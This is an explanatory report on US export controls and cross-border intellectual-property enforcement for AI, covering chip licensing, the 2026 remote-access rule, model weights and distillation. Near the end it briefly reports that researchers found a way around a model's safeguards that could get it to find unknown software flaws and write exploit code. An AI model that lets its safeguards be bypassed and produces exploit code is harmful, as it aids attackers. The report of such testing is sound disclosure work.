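# Export controls and cross-border intellectual-property enforcement for advanced AI models and services

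## What crosses the border, and which law applies to it

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to certain countries, users or uses. Intellectual property is a set of private rights over inventions, creative works and secret business information. Both affect artificial intelligence because a company building an advanced AI model needs things that other people own, often in another country. Most of the disputes in 2025 and 2026 have concerned Chinese developers who want to use American chips and models.

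The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US export rules for civilian items and for "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Private companies rely on intellectual-property law and their own contracts. Whether a foreign developer has done anything unlawful depends first on what crossed the border, because the law is different for a chip, an hour of rented computing, a model file and a page of model output.

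### Four things a developer may want

Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips. These cross borders as other goods do. The seller ships them, alone or inside a server, to a buyer, who then owns them and may later resell them to someone in a third country.

A developer who cannot buy chips can rent them through remote access, in which the owner of a data centre keeps the machines and the customer uses them over a network. The hardware does not move, but the customer sends data and programs to it and receives the results. If the customer has been training a model, the result is the model.

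An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking anyone else. Some developers publish their weights for download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control, so a foreign rival can get them only if the company sends them or someone copies them without permission.

Customers of such a closed model receive only its output. They send requests through an API, an interface that connects their software to the model on the provider's computers, and get text or code in return.

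A rival can use a model's answers for distillation, which means training one model (the "student") on the answers of another (the "teacher"). Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that the word often used to mean training the student on the teacher's probabilities for each possible output, and that it now also covers collecting ordinary questions and answers as training material. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a little further, and did not need o1's weights to do so.

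A developer can therefore partly make up for a shortage of computing power through distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model still needs chips to train on. Distillation is not illegal in itself. American companies accuse several Chinese laboratories of *unauthorised* distillation, meaning distillation that breaks the provider's terms or relies on false accounts or blocked access, but that label does not determine how a court would rule.

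### How an export licence works

An exporter has to know what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS sets out an order for answering these questions. The exporter first checks whether the item is "subject to the EAR", then finds its classification number on the Commerce Control List. A chart shows whether an item with that number needs a licence for the destination country.

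An item that could normally be exported without a licence may still need one if the recipient is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence, or if the exporter knows that the item will help a weapons programme. If a licence is needed and no exception applies, the exporter must apply for one and wait for approval before shipping. According to BIS, relatively few exports of dual-use items need a licence.

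Advanced AI chips are among the items that cross the border. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restates the existing position that a supplier needs a licence to provide such chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a group of countries that includes China. The requirement therefore still applies when a Chinese company orders through a foreign subsidiary.

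Approval may come with conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers applications to sell certain chips to China. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. BIS also requires a list of remote users with a base or a parent company in China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

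Whether an export needs a licence often depends on what the exporter knows. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and BIS (2025) has warned companies that they may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. A chip dealer therefore gains no protection by deliberately not asking questions.

These rules depend on someone sending an item to someone else, which makes them hard to apply to computing services. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no general duty to ask about a customer's nationality. Americans still could not knowingly use such a service to help certain foreign missile programmes, or chemical and biological weapons work anywhere.

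If the reasoning in the same opinion is applied to a foreign developer who trains a model on rented American machines and downloads the weights, nobody clearly has to apply for a licence. BIS reasoned that when a customer exports data produced on rented machines, the provider is not normally the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. A customer outside the United States cannot be the exporter either, because the EAR reserve that role for a person inside the country. BIS was writing about data in general, years before anyone rented a data centre to train a large language model.

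The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other listed countries. The licence requirement still applies to the chips, not to the rental itself. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), therefore reads the rule as narrowing BIS's older position without entirely overturning it.

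BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) briefly added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list. BIS never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the classification for weights among the parts that BIS removed. Weights may still be subject to export controls. The Wiley lawyers point out that BIS has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export, and a file of weights at least resembles software. But no entry on the list now names weights, and the general categories were written before the technology existed.

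BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the closest official text on an AI model's answers. It responds to a company's question about online shops whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS replied that no software leaves the country, because the foreign user sends data in and gets processed data back, but that "there may be export of technology in this context". It did not say when. This reservation could matter more for an AI model than for the programs BIS had in mind, because a model can return working code or detailed technical instructions.

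### How intellectual property and contracts work

The private side involves several separate rights. A patent protects an invention, and the inventor has to apply for it. Copyright protects original expression, such as a book or computer code, and in most countries it arises automatically when somebody creates the work. *Introduction to the International Intellectual Property Legal Framework* (2023), a guide for judges from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), describes both rights. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Protection ends once the information becomes public.

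The *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, a World Trade Organization treaty, describes intellectual property rights as "private rights". Khilji explains in *Trade Related Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS)* that the owner, rather than the state, must therefore obtain, maintain and enforce them. To enforce a right, the owner must notice the infringement, identify the infringer, find a court with jurisdiction over the infringer, and prove the case. The defendant may deny copying anything and may also challenge the right itself. WIPO notes that in many cases the court finds the dispute over the right longer and more complex than the dispute over copying. An owner who wins can obtain damages and an order to stop the infringement.

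The owner also has to sue over something that happened in the country where the right exists. In WIPO's example, a US copyright exists only in the United States, so copying the work in France does not infringe it. Likewise, a Japanese patent gives its owner no claim against a factory in Australia. Many owners hold parallel rights in several countries, but each right is governed by its own national law.

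A company can use a contract to impose restrictions that no statute contains. Terms of service are the contract a user accepts in order to use a model. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owns the output but may not use the service to train competing models. OpenAI likewise bars customers from using output to develop competing models, apart from a permitted exception. Anthropic goes further in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which refuses service to companies more than half owned by firms from places Anthropic does not serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. Disputes between Anthropic and customers outside Europe go to an arbitrator in San Francisco, who applies California law.

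How much intellectual-property law helps an owner again depends on what crossed the border. A chip maker may hold many patents, but once it has sold a chip, it generally cannot use them to control what later happens to that chip (lawyers call this exhaustion). Someone who rents computing power does not copy anything of the provider's, so the provider relies mainly on the rental contract. A developer who guards its model weights has a stronger case, because the weights are plausibly a trade secret and a person who breaks in and copies the file has taken that secret. A developer who publishes weights gives up the secret and has to rely on whatever licence terms come with the download.

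Intellectual-property law is hard to apply to a model's answers. Sokhansanj rules out copyright, since an AI system cannot be an author under US law and distillation does not copy the model's code. Patents fit poorly too, because collecting answers does not by itself use a patented method. Anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers, which makes it difficult to call them trade secrets. The counterargument is that thousands of coordinated accounts may let a distiller learn more about a model than any normal customer could. Sokhansanj finds this unpersuasive so long as each answer is one that a legitimate user could have received, but accepts that the case would change if distillers obtained, say, a model's full hidden reasoning. That leaves the breach of the terms and the means of gaining access, such as a false identity, neither of which gives the company a property right in the answers.

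### Public control and private right

An owner's consent defeats an intellectual-property claim but does not remove any requirement for an export licence. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, may want to sell to a Chinese customer and still need permission from BIS. Likewise, BIS approval does not allow anyone to break Anthropic's terms.

This follows from the purpose of each system. BIS restricts exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and BIS (2026) defended the remote-access rule as a way to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Those grounds don't depend on whether an American company has lost money, which is usually the main concern for the owner of a patent or a contract claim. An American company could lose sales to a distilled customer-service chatbot that raises no security concern. A powerful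 model that its developer gives away may raise security concerns even though nobody has been wronged.

Export licensing and private IP enforcement also differ in timing. A licensing officer decides before the goods leave, whereas a private owner ordinarily sues after the damage, although courts can sometimes grant provisional orders while a case is pending. In its 2025 policy statement, BIS also reserved the power to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of Chinese parties, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Copyright owners have no comparable power. But a licence system depends on people applying for licences, which someone who steals a file of weights will not do.

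The EAR also apply to goods already abroad, including when they are sold from one foreign country to another or transferred within a single country. Through the foreign direct product rule, they cover certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment. A country's patent and copyright laws apply only within its borders. Contracts can extend a country's law abroad, since a user in Shanghai can accept Californian law with a click, but making that user pay is harder.

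The two systems overlap in some cases. Governments prosecute some trade secret thefts, using public power to enforce a private right. Anthropic forbids customers to provide access to its services where US law prohibits it, so a reseller who serves a barred customer may break both export law and the contract. Even so, the two systems cover the model's answers least, though these are the easiest of the four things for a foreign developer to get.

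| What moves | Who holds it, and how it crosses | US export controls | Intellectual property and contract | Where that leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The seller, then the buyer; by freight | Licence necessary to supply companies headquartered in China | Patent owner's control generally ends with the sale | Export controls clearly apply |
| Rented computing power | The data-centre owner keeps the chips; the customer connects over a network | Rental alone is not an export in BIS's view; the remote-access rule covers chips in data centres that supply large amounts | Rental contract | Export controls apply to large amounts; for small amounts, usually neither beyond the contract |
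| Model weights | The developer, or anyone who downloads a published model; as a file | No entry of their own since November 2026; general software and technology categories may apply | Trade secret while the developer guards them; licence terms after publication | Private law is fairly clear for theft; export law is uncertain |
| Model answers | The customer, once the provider's model has replied; through an API | No export of software; possibly an export of technology | Copyright, patent and trade secret fit badly; terms of service bind the customer who accepted them | Neither clearly applies, apart from the contract |

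## Chips sold abroad and chips rented abroad

An advanced chip remains subject to US export law long after it leaves the United States, but until November 2026 the law put few limits on who could use that chip over a network. Chinese AI companies could therefore rent chips in Malaysia or Indonesia that nobody could have sold them without a licence. The US government introduced the remote-access rule to end this practice. The rule can work only if data-centre operators know who their customers are.

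### How the EAR apply to a chip in another country

The Commerce Control List has two main entries for AI hardware, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers and other equipment that contain them. BIS decides which chips to control under these entries mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Longer numbers take more work to process, so multiplying by bit length allows a fair comparison between a chip that does many short calculations and one that does fewer long ones. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

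Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of 3A090. Some less powerful chips do too, if their performance is high for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to replace a large one.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, and a chip can reach a customer without ever entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule still brings such chips under the EAR, so a Malaysian company that resells Nvidia servers to a buyer in Thailand has to check the same regulations that Nvidia did. As Morrison Foerster points out, the rule's advanced computing version covers chips going to any destination, and BIS kept that scope when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

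Whether the sale needs a licence depends partly on the country. BIS groups countries by the concern they raise. Group D:1 is for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. The chip rules name Macau separately.

Since 17 November 2023, BIS has also applied a headquarters test, which requires a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to its subsidiaries, wherever the chips are going.

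### From the first controls to the China licences of 2026

BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. They depended on both a chip's processing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the H800 for Chinese customers, with the processing speed of its leading H100 chip but slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the H800 under control, and added the headquarters test.

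In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS went much further and issued a worldwide licensing system, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Buyers in a few partner countries, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, would have had the easiest access to chips. Most other countries would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import, while China and other embargoed countries remained largely shut out. BIS also added the control on model weights that it has since cancelled.

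The AI Diffusion Rule already restricted renting. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, some buyers in partner countries had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside that group of countries, and BIS counted renting out computing power as a transfer. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export.

Chip companies and several US partners protested the rule. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not formally repeal it for another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not tell for a long time which parts of the rule still mattered, because some parts only restated older BIS guidance.

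One such part was the headquarters test. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test for the most powerful chips into the same section of the EAR as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, suppliers asked whether the headquarters test had lapsed too. BIS replied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the test had applied throughout, because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

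Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed. But suppliers had to ask, which suggests that at least some of them had read BIS's May 2025 announcement as a relaxation. Tech Times puts the possible gap at eighteen months, during which Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licences. That figure seems inconsistent with the dates, since only about a year passed between the announcement and BIS's guidance.

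BIS had meanwhile made direct sales to China easier. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that on 15 January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100, among the chips that qualify.

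BIS attaches conditions meant to protect American buyers. The seller may ship at most half as much of the product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and production for China may not take factory capacity from American orders. The government also raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds. An outside laboratory must test each shipment in the United States before it goes to China, so a chip made in Taiwan can incur the tariff on the way.

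Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify. In 2026, a Chinese company had little chance of getting a licence to buy them, but it could still try to rent them.

### Why renting stayed outside the licence system

Before November 2026, a licence was usually an issue only when a supplier delivered the chips. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy Nvidia servers without a licence. It could then rent them to a company in Beijing, because BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing left the rental outside the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

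In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they knew that the operator would train AI models there for Chinese parties, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies), who may not knowingly support such training even if all the chips are already abroad and they never handle them.

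These provisions depended on the model's intended use. A commercial laboratory that trained a general-purpose chatbot and published the weights gave the operator that rented it the chips no particular reason to suspect a weapons programme, even if an army could later download the weights. The US-person rules were also of little use against a Malaysian operator with Malaysian staff.

### What the remote-access rule requires

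The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final rule", which means it already applies while BIS takes comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. Its text uses "Super Intelligence" for the same chips that older rules describe with "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the term.

BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, on how unusual this is: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

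Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip needs a licence if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that it will go into a data centre that directly or indirectly gives a significant volume of computing power to a company covered by the headquarters test. A licence is therefore still required if a reseller stands between the data centre and the Chinese user. BIS considers applications case by case.

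The requirement applies to data centres "wherever located", so a site in Norway is treated the same as one in Thailand. But a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, so an American cloud company that rents a Chinese customer access to a chip in Virginia appears to remain under BIS's older, more permissive view.

A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in total, either at one data centre or across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese developer could rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators and stay under the limit at every site. If it then connected the sites to train a single model, they might count as linked. Experiments and answering customers' questions are easier to split across separate sites than training,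 because they do not need all the chips to exchange data constantly.

It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. Wiley's summary refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies". A data centre renting 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese tenants would be well below the threshold if the tenants were counted separately, but above it if they were counted together.

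**Changes of use.** Under the EAR, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in what an item is used for, even if the item does not move. A data centre that bought its chips to serve Indonesian banks may therefore need a licence when it signs a large Chinese customer two years later. The duty falls on whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another party, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US content does not apply.

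**Existing customers.** Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Otherwise, BIS says, they will "face future export restrictions". For an operator that expects to buy the next generation of chips, those restrictions could be worse than losing one tenant. Operators must have the licence by the deadline, so one that applies in good time could still miss it if BIS takes too long. A separate 30-day grace period covers certain shipments already on their way.

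No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception lets large Chinese consumer companies keep part of their overseas business running. It is also hard to police, because a chip used to rank videos can later help train a language model.

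### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

Nvidia's standard server version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800 per chip, so a total TPP of 12 million equals about 758 chips, close to the 750 some news reports use.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000. In the later B300, Nvidia mainly increased the speed of 4-bit operations, so those give the chip its highest TPP.

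| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 1,979 | 8 | about 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 | about 4,500 | 8 | about 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | about 13,500 | 4 | about 54,000 | 223 |

These speeds are for ordinary ("dense") calculations, as the EAR require. Nvidia also advertises the higher speeds a chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but a TPP calculated from those will be too high.

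The B300 result shows a weakness in the measure. Developers often train models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and use 4-bit numbers mainly to run them afterwards. A customer who wants B300s for training therefore uses up the allowance on 4-bit performance that may be of limited use for training.

A cluster just under the threshold is small by the standards of the leading laboratories, but still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At the same processing speed, 757 H100s would need about five months to do the same work. DeepSeek's figure excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments, and a leading model in late 2026 needs far more computing power than V3 did. The rule can therefore do much more to slow a company trying to compete with the leading laboratories than to stop one from training a capable model.

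TPP also measures speed, not how long the chips are used. A company that rents 700 H100s for two years gets far more computing done than one that rents 1,400 for a month, yet only the second needs a licence. BIS could have limited total computing work instead, but an operator can count chips in advance and cannot easily predict how long each customer will stay.

### Five more countries and the problem of diversion

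A Chinese company can also get chips by diversion, in which a buyer in one country orders them lawfully and then passes them on, physically or by other means, to someone who is not allowed to have them. Rules on renting chips don't prevent this. BIS considers the risk of diversion too high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so it has added a licence requirement for all advanced chips going there, whoever the customer is. It can add further countries.

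Companies with a US headquarters or an American parent are exempt in these five countries as long as someone in the transaction files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor must apply even if all its customers are Malaysian. The exemption makes sense if American companies are less likely to divert chips, or at least easier to punish when they do. It also gives them a commercial advantage over local firms that have done nothing wrong.

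Some evidence supports the choice of region. Stan mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, appears alongside a summary of a *New York Times* story about Speedmatrix, which reportedly operated Nvidia chips for China's Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Smuggling and hosting are different problems, however. A licence for Malaysia lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips arrive, but if the buyer is a real data centre, the important question is who its customers will be.

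BIS has threatened governments as well as companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licences for chips, downgrade its export status, or put companies there on the Entity List.

The rule also partly closes another route, in which a Chinese company designs its own advanced chip and has a foreign factory make it. BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it has not approved the designer. The factory or packaging company has to rebut that presumption before it can ship the chip without the corresponding licence, and it now has fewer ways to do so when the designer or its parent company is in a country that faces a licence requirement.

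### What has happened so far

Companies reacted within days. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, gave up a contract for Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre the same week as the announcement. 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. A complete stop would exceed what the rule requires, because suppliers can apply for licences and American customers are exempt.

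The Indonesian contract shows that a serious developer wants far more chips than the threshold. The Business Times gives a late-November price of $7.19 per hour for one B300. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, more than ten times the number that requires a licence, or about 800 chips for three years. The actual contract may have involved other Blackwell chips or a lower price, but a lower price would have covered more chips.

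The rental price of a B300 was $7.72 at the end of October, 7% higher than it was later. Data centres in Asia have also begun asking American companies whether they want the capacity that Chinese customers may give up. The price drop and the inquiries are both consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though rental prices also fall when new chips come onto the market.

Moonshot depends heavily on rented computing power and has preferred foreign suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. According to 陳, the next model, Kimi K4, could be delayed until mid-2027, and Chinese data centres cannot make up the shortfall.

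Moonshot has not confirmed this worst-case estimate. Under the rule, the company can still rent computing power below the threshold, and data centres can apply for licences to serve it above that. Moonshot has reportedly rented more computing power in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. The 12 million TPP limit also applies in Europe, but European buyers do not face the additional licence requirement for chips going to the five listed countries.

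A delay at Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is weaker evidence of the rule's effect. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but did not. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation. The remote-access rule was only a week old when Reuters published, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was late. But the source expected the rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, a shortage of computing power may also be pushing Chinese developers to use what they have more efficiently.

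### Objections to the rule

Operators complain most readily about the work compliance requires, and this complaint is reasonable. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. But a data centre often rents space and power to a second company, which owns the servers and rents them to a third, so the owner of the building may never learn what the servers are used for. If the account of Speedmatrix is accurate, a landlord in Johor could have checked its own tenant carefully without discovering Alibaba's involvement.

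The exception for recommender systems makes the task harder because the operator has to know what each customer runs as well as who the customer is. Many customers will not want the operator to inspect their programs. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also suggests that industry use the comment period to question the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

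BIS will also have much more work. Its licensing officers must now handle shipments to five more countries and applications due in February from existing data centres, and the bureau must read the monthly reports. Each case may involve a chain of owners in several jurisdictions. If BIS has too few staff, companies that apply will face delays, which dishonest companies will avoid by not applying. The bureau must also explain to companies a text that other departments wrote.

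The sharpest legal dispute is over whether earlier data centres could lawfully give Chinese companies remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" on this question in the rule. BIS's published opinions had given operators good reason to think that such arrangements were lawful. It is also hard to see why the government needed a new rule to restrict renting if it had been unlawful all along.

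BIS has a better argument where the chips were sold to a company that failed the headquarters test, because that sale needed a licence whatever happened afterwards. Even then, BIS's May 2026 guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) takes this to include operators who may have received chips without a valid licence. The permission did not excuse whoever sold the chips, and BIS can withdraw it. An operator who now applies for a licence to keep an existing Chinese customer also has to tell BIS about business that BIS may consider unlawful from the start.

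## Model weights and model answers under export law

Chip controls limit who can train and run advanced models, but they do not cover the weights that training produces. BIS considered the risk of diversion greater for weights than for chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. In January 2025 it therefore added weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time, under classification 4E091.

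### Classification 4E091

The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ by the usual estimation method, about a thirtieth of that threshold. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, 16,000 H100s would need about seven months to reach the threshold.

BIS chose to control weights because a rival cannot easily reproduce them. Developers often publish a model's architecture (the design and arrangement of its calculations), and competitors can work out much of the rest, but they would have to repeat the training to produce equivalent weights.

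Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), BIS would have reviewed each application with a presumption of denial. A licence exception for recipients from allied countries made the control less strict. BIS also accepted that American developers might need to store weights abroad to serve foreign customers well, and meant to allow this under strict security conditions.

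The control also applied to some models that had never been in the United States. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a new foreign direct product rule covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. A Paris laboratory that trained a closed model on Nvidia chips could have needed a US licence to send the model to a customer in India.

The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also lists a new "red flag" (a sign of a possible violation that a company should not ignore) for companies that rent out computing power. It applied when they helped certain foreign-headquartered customers train a model that 4E091 would cover. Such a customer would probably want to download the weights afterwards, and BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing left it unclear who, if anyone, was responsible for getting a licence for the download.

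BIS treated having a model's weights and using the model as separate matters. It required no licence for open-weight models and put no new restrictions on using closed models through an API. It wanted foreign customers to keep access to the most advanced models while the weights stayed somewhere secure.

A training-compute threshold is easy to state, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. A developer with more efficient methods could use fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train a model as capable as one above the threshold.

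Nobody had to apply for a licence under 4E091, because BIS announced two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster reports that the entry stayed on the list until the remote-access rule removed it on 19 November 2026.

### What still restricts unpublished weights

The EAR still cover many items that have no entry of their own on the control list. These items, which exporters call EAR99, can go to most countries without a licence, but the rules on dangerous uses and users still apply.

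A more general entry for software or technology might also cover weights, but it is hard to say which of the two they are. The EAR define software as programs, meaning instructions that a computer can carry out, and technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so they contain no instructions in the ordinary sense, but the model cannot run without them. BIS described AI models as "software programs" in 2025 but put their weights in the part of the list for technology. The regulatory definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces this wording to at least 1996, so it is weak evidence of how the definition applies to AI.

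If no general entry applies, unpublished weights are EAR99. An American developer still needs a licence to send them to an embargoed country such as Iran, to most companies on the Entity List, or to anyone it knows will use them for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries.

An American supplier needs a licence to sell one H100 to an ordinary Chinese software company, but apparently does not need one to send the same company the weights of a model trained on thousands of H100s. This gap has mattered little so far because the companies with the most advanced closed models have strong commercial reasons not to share their weights.

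BIS can also require a particular company to get a licence for specified exports by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS does not have to publish the letter or change the control list first.

### Open weights

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes most software and technology from the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting a file on a public website is enough. When a developer publishes weights this way, a company on the Entity List or a foreign army may download them, regardless of how capable the model is.

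The exclusion reflects the limits of enforcement as well as a policy choice. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. BIS would also be unable to recall a file that thousands of people had already copied.

Releases are harder to classify when a developer lets only approved researchers download a model, or forbids them to pass it on. Those weights are not available to the public without restriction, so section 734.7 may not apply.

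Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the exclusion might also help Anthropic, whose closed models are widely used. This seems doubtful for the weights, because Anthropic has sold millions of people the use of its models without making the weights public.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The law also treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Technology or source code is released when the foreign national's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone shares it in speech or writing.

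When a user in Jakarta sends a question to a model in Virginia, the user receives text, while the weights, architecture and source code stay in Virginia. On BIS's traditional view, the provider has therefore not exported the model. Besides the 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud services, Mayer Brown cites one from 2011 and notes that all three were still on BIS's website in June 2026. BIS also stated in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

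The Commerce Department departed from this view on 12 June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

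The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The concern was that users could get the model to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

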